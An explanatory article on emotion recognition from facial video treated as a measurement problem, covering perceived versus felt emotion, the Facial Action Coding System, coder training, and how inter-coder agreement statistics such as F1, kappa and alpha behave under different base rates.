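# Emotion recognition from video as a measurement problem: facial action coding, label standards and the limits of supervised emotion detection

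## What can be measured from video of a face

Emotion recognition from video uses software to infer emotional states, such as happiness or anger, from recordings of people's faces. Computer scientists began studying faces in the 1970s to identify people and turned to facial expressions in the 1990s, according to *Automated Face Analysis for Affective Computing* (Cohn and De la Torre, 2014). By then, psychologists had developed detailed schemes for annotating facial behaviour, and recordings annotated this way could be used to train the software. Applications followed in marketing, teaching software, entertainment and mental health.

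The software learns from examples that people have labelled, and its developers score it against more labels of the same kind, so what it measures depends on what those people recorded. They can record which muscles moved, what viewers see in the expression, or what the person felt, and these labels can differ without contradicting each other. In a clip of a job applicant who smiles for two seconds after a question, the lip corners might rise and the cheeks lift, most viewers might see a happy person, and the applicant might be anxious and hoping to be liked.

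### Movement, perceived emotion and felt emotion

Facial movement is visible action, such as the lip corners going up, staying up for a moment and coming down, and it can be described without guessing its cause. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of the evidence on faces and emotion, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) distinguish this movement from "facial expression", a term they reserve for a facial configuration that someone has taken to express an inner state.

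Perceived emotion is the emotion observers attribute to the person filmed. It depends on the observers and on what else they can see. Observers usually read a smile with raised cheeks as enjoyment, but Cohn and De la Torre point out that the same smile conveys embarrassment when the head drops and turns aside. They also note that viewers tend to read a brief smile with a single peak as polite.

Video of a face does not record felt emotion, the emotional state of the person filmed. Researchers have to infer it by asking the person, measuring bodily responses, or assuming that a situation produced a particular emotion, for example that a sad film made its audience sad. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) note in *Faking It Isn’t Making It* that people's reports can be biased or lack insight, and that people can react differently to the same situation.

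Facial movements can differ from feelings because two systems of nerves control the face, one involuntary and one voluntary. Dawel and colleagues cite patients with damage to one system who can smile on request but do not smile at a pleasant event, and patients with the opposite pattern. In most people the two systems work together, so even a heartfelt smile may be partly voluntary.

Inferring the applicant's happiness from the applicant's smile is what Barrett and colleagues call a reverse inference, an inference from an effect back to its cause. It requires the probability of happiness given a smile, written p(happiness | smile), which is easy to confuse with p(smile | happiness), the probability that a happy person smiles. An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that 20 of 100 applicants are happy at a given moment and that 16 of those 20 smile. Of the 80 who are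 not happy, 40 smile anyway because interviews call for it. Happy applicants are more likely to smile than the others (80 per cent against 50), yet only 16 of the 56 people smiling are happy, about 29 per cent. If the same people, with the same smiling habits, were at a party where 80 of the 100 were happy, 64 happy people and 10 others would smile, so 86 per cent of those smiling would be happy. The faces look the same in both places, but the percentage is higher at the party because the base rate, meaning how often the state occurs in the material, is higher.

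Dawel and her co-authors sort research on faces by three questions, each linking two of the targets just described. The production question is how a felt emotion shows in movement. The perception question is how viewers respond to the look of a face, whatever the person felt. The perceptual accuracy question is whether the viewers' reading matches the felt emotion. A study of perception needs only the applicant's clip and some viewers. A study of accuracy also needs evidence of what the applicant felt, and video databases often lack such evidence.

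Dawel and her co-authors complain that psychologists have long run studies of perception and reported them as studies of accuracy. Most of the standard photographs show expressions posed on instruction, not spontaneous ones. If the person in the photograph wrinkled their nose only because they were told to, there was no disgust for participants to recognise, and a "correct" answer is one that matches the label the researchers had in mind. Perception still matters because people act on it. A recruiter, for example, acts on how a smile looks. Dawel and her co-authors point out that impressions of trustworthiness from faces are poor guides to behaviour but still influence votes and criminal sentences.

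### Theories of what faces express

Psychologists disagree about how movement and feeling connect, and three positions come up throughout the literature on automated emotion recognition.

Basic emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman did most to establish, is a family of theories holding that evolution shaped a small set of distinct emotions, each with its own function, physiology and signal. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2025), in *Basic emotions or constructed emotions*, report that its theorists agree on at least five: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. Proponents expect each emotion to have a typical facial pattern, which people may mask or exaggerate according to their culture's norms, called display rules. The modern version is looser than the one in many textbooks. Keltner and Cordaro (2015), in *Understanding Multimodal Emotional Expressions*, reject a one-to-one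 match between emotions and sets of muscle actions. They propose probabilistic links, and patterns that unfold over time and include voice, gaze, posture and touch. On this view, the applicant's smile is some evidence of a pleasant emotion, and the rest of the body could strengthen or weaken that evidence.

The theory of constructed emotion, which Lisa Feldman Barrett first proposed in 2006, starts from the brain's task of regulating the body. On this account, categories such as anger are concepts that people learn and apply, and they do not exist in nature apart from human perception. The brain constructs each instance of emotion from past experience, the current state of the body and the situation. A category therefore needs no facial pattern of its own, and the theorists predict wide variation from one occasion to the next. *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*,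 a meta-analysis, attributes to the theory the idea that people make a "best guess" about someone else's emotion from all the information available, including the face. An applicant's smile would then have no emotional meaning that a viewer could identify without the context of the interview.

Alan Fridlund's behavioural ecology view treats expressions as social signals. He developed it in the 1990s from research on animal displays, which biologists had come to see as flexible moves in an encounter rather than involuntary signs of an inner state. Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023), in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, describe faces as tools for influencing other people. On this view, a smile invites someone to play or affiliate, and a scowl presses them to submit, whether or not the person scowling is angry. The applicant's smile is a bid for goodwill. This would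 hold even if the applicant were alone, recording answers to a webcam, because adherents regard many solitary faces as implicitly social. In *Debate*, a 2015 exchange between Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues, Fridlund did not accept that faces convey happiness, because he knew of no scientific method for confirming whether happiness is present.

Van Heijst and her co-authors tried to reconcile basic emotion theory with the theory of constructed emotion by suggesting that the first explains emotion and the second explains feeling, so the two might supplement each other. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) replied in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* that this misrepresents their theory, and that the two theories rest on incommensurate assumptions and need different methods of evaluation. People labelling video can use a record of how the face moved whichever side is right, because the dispute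 is over what else can be inferred from it.

### Ways of labelling the clip

Cohn and De la Torre distinguish three approaches to coding a face by eye: sign-based, message-based and dimensional.

A sign-based coder describes only the movement. The most widely used method is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a manual that divides visible facial movement into numbered, anatomically based action units and contains no emotion labels. For the applicant, a coder would record the lip corner puller and perhaps the cheek raiser, and could add how strong each one was. Whether those movements go with happiness is a separate question, which researchers can investigate by experiment or observation.

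In message-based labelling, an observer watches the clip and names an emotion, often from a short list such as happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The label records perceived emotion, but people readily treat it as a record of felt emotion because they assume the face directly shows what a person feels. Cohn and De la Torre call this assumption appealing but problematic. They note that without context, it can be difficult to tell the exaltation of winning a hard match from the rage of losing one.

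Dimensional labelling replaces the list of emotions with a few continuous scales, usually valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from sleepy or calm to highly activated. Excitement and contentment are both pleasant, but excitement is higher in arousal. Fear and gloom are both unpleasant, and fear is higher in arousal. A viewer might rate the applicant's emotion as mildly pleasant and fairly high in arousal. The psychologists Russell and Bullock proposed in 1985 that emotions lie around a circle with these two axes. In the same year, Watson and Tellegen rotated the axes to get separate scales for positive and negative affect. Others have added a third dimension for dominance.

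The scales capture fine differences in intensity, raters need little training to use them, and the average over many independent raters is stable even when individual raters differ considerably. But pride and joy get nearly the same scores, and a valence score doesn't record what in the face prompted it.

The three approaches do not match the three targets one to one. A viewer who ticks "happy" and a viewer who rates valence at 0.6 are both reporting perceived emotion, one as a category and the other as a number. All three approaches, as Cohn and De la Torre describe them, rely on observers, so none of them records felt emotion. If the applicant filled in the same valence and arousal scales about the interview, those ratings would bear on felt emotion. A dataset described only as having "valence labels" therefore leaves unclear whether the labels are for perceived or felt emotion.

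### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent measurements of the same thing give the same result. One coder may label the same clip differently on different days, and two coders may label it differently from each other. For ratings on a scale, researchers must also choose what counts as the same result. Suppose one viewer rates the pleasantness of three smiles as 2, 4 and 5, and another rates them as 4, 6 and 7. The two viewers never give the same rating, but their ratings are perfectly consistent because the second viewer's are always two points higher. Consistency is enough for a researcher who wants to know which smile looked most pleasant, but one who plans to flag every smile rated above 5 also needs the viewers to agree on the numbers.

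Validity is how far a measurement supports the interpretation placed on it. If two assistants time a job applicant's smile on video, and both get two seconds that day and again the next, the figure is a reliable and valid measure of how long the smile lasted. If a recruiter then reads it as a measure of enthusiasm for the job, the figure is just as reliable, but the timing doesn't support that interpretation, because the applicant may smile for two seconds at everyone. Since the same number can be valid for one purpose and not for another, it makes little sense to ask whether a label is valid until someone has said what they take it to show.

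Viewers can also agree on an emotion label without the label being correct. Dawel and her co-authors observe that even emoticons, which have no feelings, can produce high agreement when people name the emotion shown. Adding viewers does not solve this, because averaging removes their random errors but keeps the errors they share. If most viewers take a polite smile for a happy one, a larger panel will only make the wrong label more stable. Low reliability, however, does limit how valid the labels can be, because when two coders give incompatible labels to the applicant's clip, at least one of them must be wrong about whatever the label is supposed to capture.

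### How a model learns from labels

Most systems use supervised learning. Developers start with clips that each have a reference label, which they treat as correct, and divide them into a training set and a test set. The model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, takes in a clip or a single frame and returns a score for each possible label. A training procedure compares those scores with the reference label, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. Some models treat every frame separately, while others take in the sequence and can use the speed at which a smile appears and fades. The developers then run the trained model on the test set, ideally clips of people who do not appear in the training set, and measure how well its output matches the reference labels. Barrett, Adolphs and their co-authors describe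 a public challenge on still images that worked this way. The organisers released training images two weeks before the deadline, the entrants tuned their algorithms on them, and the final evaluation used only the test set. Thirty-eight groups announced that they would take part, and four submitted results.

This kind of test score measures how well the model reproduces the labels. If viewers supplied them, a perfect score means that the model predicts what such viewers will write. If they labelled the anxious applicant "happy", a model that detected the anxiety would be marked wrong for not repeating their mistake. That is acceptable for some products, since a firm that trains people for interviews may well want to know how a smile comes across. But some companies have promised to detect emotion itself. Barrett, Adolphs and their co-authors cite Microsoft's promise that its Emotion API would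 detect from video what a person was feeling. Testing that promise requires a measure of felt emotion, which viewers' labels do not provide.

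## How coders describe a face with the Facial Action Coding System

The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen built the Facial Action Coding System on the work of the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö, who around 1970 worked out which muscles produce which visible changes in the face. According to *Automated Face Analysis for Affective Computing*, Ekman and Friesen developed their units by comparing the shading in images of different expressions, recording the electrical activity of facial muscles, and stimulating muscles electrically to see what moved. They published the manual in 1978 and revised it with Joseph Hager in 2002. The current edition has 527 pages, and there is a separate 197-page Investigator's Guide for people who design studies. The Paul Ekman Group, which sells both, advises coders on its *Facial Action Coding System* page to score only with the 2002 version.

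Ekman and Friesen gave separate action units to movements that a trained observer can tell apart, so the units do not match muscles one to one. The inner part of the forehead muscle, for example, lifts the inner end of the eyebrow (AU 1), and the outer part lifts the outer end (AU 2). Three other muscles, which usually act together to lower the brows and draw them inwards, share AU 4. Depending on the version, FACS has between 33 and 44 action units, along with many codes for other movements, such as turning the head or wiping the lips.

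Clark, Kessinger and colleagues (2020), in *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, point out that FACS coders score only clearly visible movement. They leave out sweat, tears, changes in skin colour and slight changes in muscle tone. If a job applicant smiles and blushes, for example, coders will record only the smile.

### Coding one smile

Suppose a coder has a clip of that applicant smiling for about two seconds after a question. The coder first finds a moment when the applicant's face is at rest, because FACS codes describe changes from a person's neutral face. A permanent crease between the brows, for example, counts as evidence of AU 4 only if it deepens. The criteria for AU 5, the upper lid raiser, in UC San Diego's *FACS Visual Reference* also depend on the resting face. If a person's upper lids normally cover the top of the iris, raising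 them until almost the whole iris shows is a slight AU 5. If the whole iris already shows at rest, the coder has to see some of the white of the eye above it to give the same score. Two people whose eyes look identical in a photograph could therefore get different codes.

Next, the coder finds the onset, apex and offset of the smile, the points where it begins, is strongest and has faded. In *FACS Background*, Erika Rosenberg, who trains FACS coders, explains that coders watch in slow motion and frame by frame, and keep going back to normal speed. The frames show when a movement started, and normal speed makes it easier to see that something moved.

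The coder then works out which combination of units would produce all the changes. The muscles themselves are not visible, so the coder infers their action from the movement of the skin and from new furrows, creases and bulges. The applicant's lip corners move up and outwards, which points to AU 12, the lip corner puller. The lips part, which is AU 25. The cheeks have lifted and the eyes have narrowed a little, which is harder to attribute because AU 6, AU 7 or AU 12 alone might be responsible. Units that occur together often change each other's appearance, so the manual also describes combinations.

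Coders also score each unit's intensity on a five-letter scale: A for a trace, B for slight, C for marked, D for severe and E for the maximum. The manual defines the evidence needed for each letter unit by unit. For AU 1, the inner brow raiser, a B requires either slightly raised inner brow corners or slight wrinkles in the middle of the forehead. A C requires both signs, at least one of them marked, and a D requires both to be at least severe. Children may never show the forehead wrinkles, so for them the coder relies on the brow, and if the coder did not see the brow move, the evidence that it has risen must be marked, not just slight. The criteria for AU 5 are adjusted similarly for deep-set eyes and for some Asian faces, in which the white above the iris may never appear.

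The letters rank intensities, but the step from A to B need not be the same size as the step from C to D. Researchers still often convert them to numbers from 1 to 5. *Smiling doctor, satisfied patient* (Schneider, Zerbini and colleagues, 2025), a study of 52 medical students who each held a consultation with an actor playing a patient, multiplied each unit's intensity by its duration. On that measure, a level-4 smile lasting two seconds equals a level-2 smile lasting four seconds. This is a workable summary, but it has no basis in the coding rules.

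Coders put R or L before the number when only the right or left side of the face moves, and A when both sides move but one moves more. An A after the number marks intensity, so R12A means a trace of lip corner pull on the right. Other codes show that the person was speaking, which moves the mouth even without a smile, or that part of the face was hidden. If a hand covers the mouth, the coder should record that the lower face was out of view, not that AU 12 was absent. In *Children's Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing*, a study of children's smiles, Mui, Goudbeek and colleagues (2016) treated 4 of their 130 clips as missing data because the video was too poor to tell what the face had done.

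A coder might write 6B+12C+25, with the times of onset, apex and offset, without using the word "smile". Rosenberg explains that FACS researchers often prefer to call such a group of movements a facial event because "expression" suggests that it shows an inner state, and she thinks most facial behaviour probably does not.

Rosenberg calls this kind of coding "quite objective", since the coder does not have to decide what the movement means. But the coder must still judge which muscle made a wrinkle and whether the wrinkle is slight or marked, and two careful coders can differ on both.

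### Units that are easy to confuse

AU 6, the cheek raiser, and AU 7, the lid tightener, come from different parts of the muscle that circles the eye. The outer part lifts the cheek and draws skin towards the eye from the temple and cheek. The inner part, in the eyelids, tightens them and raises the lower one. Both narrow the eye opening, so coders cannot tell which acted from narrowing alone. Crow's feet are a better clue because, of the two, only AU 6 produces them.

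When both units act at once, AU 6 tends to hide AU 7. According to the UC San Diego reference, the lid movement is then hard to see, especially without motion. In a video, the coder can look for a moment when the lower lid tightens before the cheek has risen or relaxes while the cheek stays up, but a photograph doesn't show this sequence. A coder who did not see the lower lid move needs stronger evidence to score AU 7 at the slight level, with both a markedly narrowed eye opening and bulging skin on the lower lid.

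Lowering the brow (AU 4) can narrow the eye from above, so a coder who sees a frown must be certain that the lower lid has also risen before adding AU 7. Wrinkling the nose (AU 9) can also hide AU 7.

The main difficulty in coding a broad smile is that AU 12 can produce all the usual signs of AU 6. A strong pull on the lip corners pushes the cheeks up, narrows the eyes and can crease the skin around them, even if the muscle around the eye has not contracted. A coder therefore needs more evidence to score AU 6 when AU 12 is present, and Mui and colleagues note that the 2002 manual is stricter on this point than the earlier one. Under the older rules, a coder could score AU 6 merely because a smile was big. The stricter rules reduce that mistake, but they may lead a coder to miss a modest AU 6 in a broad smile.

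Many researchers have taken the combination of AU 6 and AU 12, called a Duchenne smile, as a sign of real enjoyment, and AU 12 alone as a merely social smile. However, Mui and colleagues cite several studies in which people produced Duchenne smiles on purpose. If the rule for AU 6 changes, the number of "genuine" smiles coded in the same video changes too. Comparing a database coded in the 1990s with one coded after 2002 is therefore risky unless the researchers know which criteria each set of coders used.

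Researchers also differ on whether AU 7 belongs in the definition of a genuine smile. Mui and colleagues counted only AU 6 with AU 12. Schneider and colleagues counted AU 12 with AU 6, AU 7 or both. They reported that the medical students' smiles met this definition about 50 per cent of the time, and concluded that genuine and social smiles were about equally common. Under the narrower definition, genuine smiles would make up at most about a quarter of the smiling time. In a consultation of about seven minutes, the average student showed AU 12 for 116 seconds, AU 7 for 85 seconds and AU 6 for only 28 seconds. At least half of the smiling that the study classed as genuine therefore probably involved AU 7 without AU 6.

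The lips cause similar trouble. AU 23 tightens the lips and AU 24 presses them together. Both use the muscle that circles the mouth and make the red part of the lips look thinner. The coder looks for pressure between the lips, which indicates AU 24. AU 23 can occur with the mouth open or in only one lip. Speech makes the decision harder because saying "p", "b" or "m" also presses the lips together. Noldus, in *From subjective to objective facial data*, says lip units are often the hardest to code. Noldus sells FaceReader, automatic face-coding software, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty of manual coding, but the problem is real. If the applicant's mouth tightens for a fraction of a second before the answer, one coder may write 23 and another 24.

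### Every unit or a chosen few

A coder who applies FACS in full scores every unit that moves, but many research questions require far fewer. Mui and colleagues wanted to know whether eight-year-olds in the Netherlands and China smile more when they play a guessing game with a friend than when alone, so their coder scored only AU 6 and AU 12. The coder watched clips of about five seconds each, without sound and without knowing the study's hypotheses.

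Coding only two units is much quicker, but it leaves gaps that are easy to misread later. Suppose a child who has just lost lowers the brows (AU 4) and pulls the lip corners down. The coder would record zeros for the two smile units and nothing about the frown. If an engineer added these clips to a training set and treated every unmarked unit as absent, the model would learn from an obvious frown labeled "no AU 4". The unmarked units should count as unknown, since nobody looked for them.

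EMFACS (Emotion FACS) is a different kind of selective coding. The coder scans the video for core combinations of units that earlier research has linked to particular emotions and codes only the events that contain one. According to the Paul Ekman Group, this saves time but makes agreement harder, because two coders must agree on which events to code as well as how to code them. The selection also limits what researchers can discover. If anger often appeared in a form outside the core combinations, an EMFACS coder would not code it, whereas full coding would record it.

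Coders also choose between recording events and recording frames. According to UC San Diego's *face detection* page, the usual FACS record gives the beginning, end and peak frame of each action, with its intensity at the peak. The applicant's two-second smile would be one event, or 50 frames with AU 12 present in a video with 25 frames per second. In a one-minute clip, that is about 3 per cent of the 1,500 frames. Counting events shows how often the applicant smiled. Counting frames shows how long the smiling lasted in total, which could be the same for one long smile and five short ones.

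Many computer systems learn from single frames, so developers often have to convert events into frame labels. They can easily mark every frame between onset and offset as showing AU 12. Intensity is harder to convert because the event record has only one letter, for the peak. If developers copied a C to all 50 frames, the first few would be labeled "marked" despite showing barely any movement.

Others avoid the problem by coding only the strongest frame. Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss (2019), in *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*, used recordings of 80 people imitating standard photographs of emotional expressions. An editor with FACS training picked a still from each video where the expression peaked, judging by its intensity and how closely it matched the prototype. The coders then scored the stills, using the person's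 neutral face and the moving sequence for reference. This method produces a collection of clear examples, whereas a webcam recording of an interview is mostly neutral faces, half-formed movements and speech.

### Training, certification and time

Most people teach themselves FACS from the manual. They study the appearance of each unit, practise making the movement on their own faces, and code example pictures and videos. The Paul Ekman Group estimates that this takes 50 to 100 hours, closer to 50 for someone who studies two hours a day, five days a week. Rosenberg teaches a five-day workshop that covers the same material. Noldus estimates that becoming an expert, which requires more than finishing the manual, takes several hundred hours.

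To be certified, coders must pass a test of 34 questions based on video clips. Their codes must reach an agreement of at least .70 with those of experts, calculated with a formula that the next section explains. The Paul Ekman Group, which sells the test, calls it the only available standard of proficiency. It also warns researchers that passing shows a person can recognise the units, but that coding real recordings reliably takes further practice and certified coders vary considerably in experience.

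The larger cost is the coding itself. Rosenberg gives an average of 100 minutes of work for one minute of behaviour, with more for active faces and complicated events. Skiendziel and colleagues cite a figure of up to two hours per minute of video. Their own coders needed 10 to 15 minutes for each still, although posed expressions in good light are about as easy as the material gets. With eight stills for each of the 80 people, the work comes to about 133 hours. (Their article gives 13.3 hours, but 80 people at 100 minutes each makes ten times that.)

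Schneider and colleagues report one of the slowest coding rates. Their certified coder needed about 20 hours to code one seven-minute consultation, or almost three hours per minute of video. At that rate the 52 consultations would take more than 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work. To save time, the team coded only the students' faces, not those of the actors playing the patients. Time also limited their check of the coding to a second set of codes for 30 seconds from each of a fifth of the videos, roughly five minutes out of six hours.

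At these prices, researchers can afford full coding only for small collections, and often only one coder sees most of the material. The cost also explains much of the interest in automatic coding, but the software has to learn action units from examples that human coders have labeled.

### From action units to emotions

A finished record such as 6B+12C+25 lists action units without naming an emotion. Translating those units into an emotion requires a separate set of rules. The Investigator's Guide has a table of the combinations that basic emotion theory predicts for each emotion, and the FACSAID database also provides interpretations. EMFACS is a way of choosing what to code, and someone still has to translate the resulting action units into emotions. The Paul Ekman Group gives the EMFACS instructions only to people who have passed the FACS test.

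One widely reproduced list of predicted expressions looks like this, though lists differ in detail from one publication to another:

| Emotion | Action units | Movements |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 6+12 | cheek raiser, lip corner puller |
| Sadness | 1+4+15 | inner brow raiser, brow lowerer, lip corner depressor |
| Surprise | 1+2+5B+26 | inner and outer brow raisers, slight upper lid raiser, jaw drop |
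| Fear | 1+2+4+5+7+20+26 | inner and outer brow raisers, brow lowerer, upper lid raiser, lid tightener, lip stretcher, jaw drop |
| Anger | 4+5+7+23 | brow lowerer, upper lid raiser, lid tightener, lip tightener |
| Disgust | 9+15+17 | nose wrinkler, lip corner depressor, chin raiser |

With such a list, a small disagreement about movement can lead to a large disagreement about emotion. Surprise and fear share both brow raisers, the upper lid raiser and the jaw drop, so a coder who misses the other units in a frightened face will record something close to surprise. Anger on this list includes AU 23, so if one coder scores a tightened mouth as AU 23 and another scores it as AU 24, only the first record matches exactly. The applicant's smile counts as happiness if the coder scores AU 6, but not if the coder decides that AU 12 alone pushed up the cheeks.

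Even with perfect coding, the translation from codes to emotions would be open to doubt, because the lists rest on hypotheses. A researcher could wrongly infer happiness even when a coder has correctly recorded that the cheek raiser and the lip corner puller moved. Someone who accepts Fridlund's view of faces as social signals could use the same codes and read the applicant's smile as an attempt to win goodwill. A later section covers experiments on how often people who report an emotion show its predicted expression.

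Researchers often infer emotions from facial movements without checking the inference. Clark and colleagues reviewed 55 studies that used FACS, by hand or by software, to gauge people's emotional responses to products such as films. In 53 per cent of them, the researchers did not check their conclusions against any other measure of emotion, such as asking the participants how they felt. Readers of those studies would be unable to tell whether a smile at a product meant that the person liked it.

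According to Clark and colleagues, FaceReader scores emotions and action units separately. Its developers trained one set of classifiers to recognise emotions, using 980 photographs of people posing them, and another set to recognise action units, using pictures from a different database that FACS coders had scored. The program's "happy" score therefore comes from learned resemblance to faces posed as happy, and nobody needs to have coded AU 6 or AU 12 in the clip. A user cannot tell from the emotion score which movements produced it. People often describe programs that score emotions as automated FACS, which can mislead because it suggests that the program first finds the action units and then looks them up in a table.

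## How agreement between coders is calculated

Careful coders can disagree, so researchers usually have a second person code part of the video and report how well the two records match. They can choose from dozens of formulas. According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), Krippendorff's alpha dominates in communication research and Cohen's kappa in other fields, and 20 indices gave significantly different results when compared on the same data.

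Suppose two coders look for AU 24, the lip pressor, in a 40-second video of a job applicant, which has 1,000 frames at 25 frames per second. Each coder marks 30 frames: one marks frames 101 to 130 and the other marks frames 116 to 145. Both coders marked the unit in 15 frames, only one did in 30, and neither did in the remaining 955.

### Raw agreement, the Ekman-Friesen index and F1

Raw agreement is the share of frames on which the coders made the same decision, whether "present" or "absent". Here it is (15 + 955) / 1,000, or 97 per cent. It counts both kinds of match equally, and in nearly all the matches here both coders chose "absent". A coder who marked every frame "absent" would also reach 97 per cent agreement with either of the two.

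The Ekman-Friesen index leaves out the units that neither coder scored. *MaqFACS (Macaque Facial Action Coding System) can be used to document facial movements in Barbary macaques* gives the formula, under the name Wexler's agreement:

index = 2 × (units both coders scored) / (units scored by coder 1 + units scored by coder 2)

If one coder writes 6+12+25 for the applicant's smile and the other writes 12+25, they share two units and have written five in total. The index counts each shared unit twice, once for each coder, and divides by that total, giving 4/5, or .80. Candidates for FACS certification need .70 on this index, and Schneider and colleagues used it for the 90.5 per cent agreement in their study of medical students. It does not account for intensity, timing or chance agreement. Agreement on parted lips, which are easy to see, counts as much as agreement on AU 24.

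F1 comes from machine learning, where developers use it to compare a system's output with reference labels. Precision is the share of the system's marks that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's marks that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the system marks *m* frames, the reference has *r* marked frames, and *b* frames are marked in both, then precision is *b*/*m*, recall is *b*/*r*, and F1 simplifies to 2*b* / (*m* + *r*). This has the same form as the Ekman-Friesen index. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025) point out in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* that medical statisticians know F1 as the proportion of positive agreement.

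For the two coders and AU 24, F1 is 2 × 15 / 60, or 0.50. If the applicant then sat still for another six minutes, raw agreement would rise to 99.7 per cent and F1 would stay at 0.50. The index and F1 have the same formula, but researchers usually use the index to count the units within one facial event and F1 to count the frames that show one unit. An index of .80 and an F1 of 0.80 are therefore not comparable.

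### Kappa, alpha and agreement by chance

Kappa compares the observed agreement, Po, with the agreement expected by chance, Pe:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle and colleagues explain chance as coin-tossing. In Cohen's version, each coder tosses a coin weighted to match how often that coder uses the label. If both coders mark AU 24 in 3 per cent of frames, both coins would come up "present" in 0.03 × 0.03 of frames and "absent" in 0.97 × 0.97, so the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.942. The coders actually agree on 97 per cent of frames, so kappa is (0.97 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or 0.48. They disagree on 3 per cent of frames, about half the 5.8 per cent expected by chance.

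Other versions of kappa calculate chance agreement (Pe) differently. The Brennan-Prediger version assumes that chance makes every label equally likely, so Pe is always 0.5 for a yes-or-no label, and kappa for the same AU 24 codes is 0.94. Scott's pi assumes that both coders have the same probability of choosing each label. Many researchers think Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two coders, but it extends Scott's pi. Readers need to know which version a paper used to interpret a result such as "kappa = 0.9".

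Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. For two coders and a yes-or-no label, it is Scott's pi with a small correction for sample size, and in the AU 24 example it also gives 0.48. Researchers like it because it works with any number of coders and with missing codes. It can also treat a one-step difference on an intensity scale as a smaller disagreement than a three-step difference.

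If neither coder marks a unit anywhere, Cohen's kappa and alpha are undefined, because the agreement expected by chance is 100% and both formulas divide zero by zero.

### The effect of the base rate

Now suppose the same two coders score AU 12 in a video where the applicant smiles about half the time. Each marks 500 of 1,000 frames, and 485 of those frames are the same, so they again disagree on 30 frames.

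| Measure | AU 24: 30 frames each, 15 shared | AU 12: 500 frames each, 485 shared |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.48 | 0.94 |

For AU 12, the coders disagreed on only 30 frames and agreed that the unit was present in 485. For AU 24, the frames on which they disagreed were twice as many as those in which both saw the unit.

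The base rate also changes the agreement figures when the coders' skill stays the same. Suppose two coders, working independently, each catch 90 per cent of the frames where a unit is present and wrongly mark 2 per cent of the frames where it is absent. If the unit is present half the time, they agree on about 89 per cent of frames, with an F1 of 0.88 and a kappa of 0.78. If it is present 3 per cent of the time, raw agreement rises to 96 per cent, while F1 falls to 0.53 and kappa to 0.51. F1 and kappa fall because there are now so many frames without the unit that false marks make up 42 per cent of the frames each coder marks.

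Accuracy can be high for an action unit that coders seldom score, even when the F1 score is low. When Skiendziel and colleagues compared FaceReader with human coders, the software had an accuracy of 0.90 but an F1 score of 0.11 on AU 14, the dimpler, which the coders seldom scored. On AU 7, which they scored often, its accuracy was 0.75 and its F1 score was 0.78.

In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on BP4D+, a video database with action unit codes. They repeatedly divided the people in it into three groups and tested the network on each group in turn. AU 24 was present in 3 to 6 per cent of a group's frames, and AU 7 in 60 to 72 per cent. The average F1 was 0.21 for AU 24 and 0.89 for AU 7. The researchers also calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random frame with the unit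 than to a random frame without it. By that measure the two units were close, at 0.87 for AU 24 and 0.91 for AU 7.

F1 also makes no correction for chance, which is a weakness when units are common. A program that marked AU 7 in every frame of BP4D+ would have an F1 of about 0.80. The network's 0.89 is therefore less impressive than it looks beside the 0.21.

In *Facing Imbalanced Data*, Jeni, Cohn and De la Torre (2013) tested accuracy, F1, kappa and alpha on simulated classifiers and three databases. Unequal base rates affected all four measures, often greatly. They did not affect the area under the ROC curve, but the researchers warn that this measure can hide poor performance. They recommend publishing scores adjusted for the imbalance alongside the ordinary ones.

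### Agreement of 85 per cent and an alpha of 0.13

*LongEmo* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of questions about emotions in long videos, such as how a character's feelings change during a poker game. Two reviewers independently judged each question and its reference answer. Their first decisions matched 84.86 per cent of the time on questions about single scenes (Krippendorff's alpha 0.133) and 71.25 per cent of the time on questions about whole episodes (alpha 0.118).

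These figures describe agreement on whether to accept or reject a question, not agreement on emotion labels. If each decision was a simple yes or no, the published alpha of 0.133 and disagreement of 15.14 per cent imply that the reviewers rejected about 10 per cent of the scene questions. Out of every 1,000, both would have accepted about 828, both would have rejected about 21, and they would have split on the other 151. When one reviewer rejected a question, the other would have rejected it too only about one time in five, compared with one in ten if they had rejected questions at random. The same calculation gives a rejection rate of about 20 per cent for the episode questions.

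So the reviewers agreed that most questions were fine but agreed little on which ones were bad. This doesn't mean the finished benchmark is bad, because the team sent disputed questions back for revision and kept only those that both reviewers eventually accepted. But the 85 per cent figure is weak evidence of how well the review could pick out faulty questions, which was its purpose.

### Is kappa unfair to rare categories?

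Many statisticians consider it a fault in alpha that it can be 0.13 when coders agree 85 per cent of the time. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives an example in which two rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 radiographs. With the same 38 matches, kappa is 0.63 if they see the disease progressing in 37 per cent of the radiographs, and lower if they see it progressing in 80 per cent.

*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports two criticisms of Cohen's kappa. The first is that coders get no credit for expertise when one label dominates. Two coders may both write "absent" in 97 per cent of frames because they can see that nothing moved, but the formula uses only how often they chose that label. The second is that kappa assumes that coders always guess, even when they can see that a mouth is not moving.

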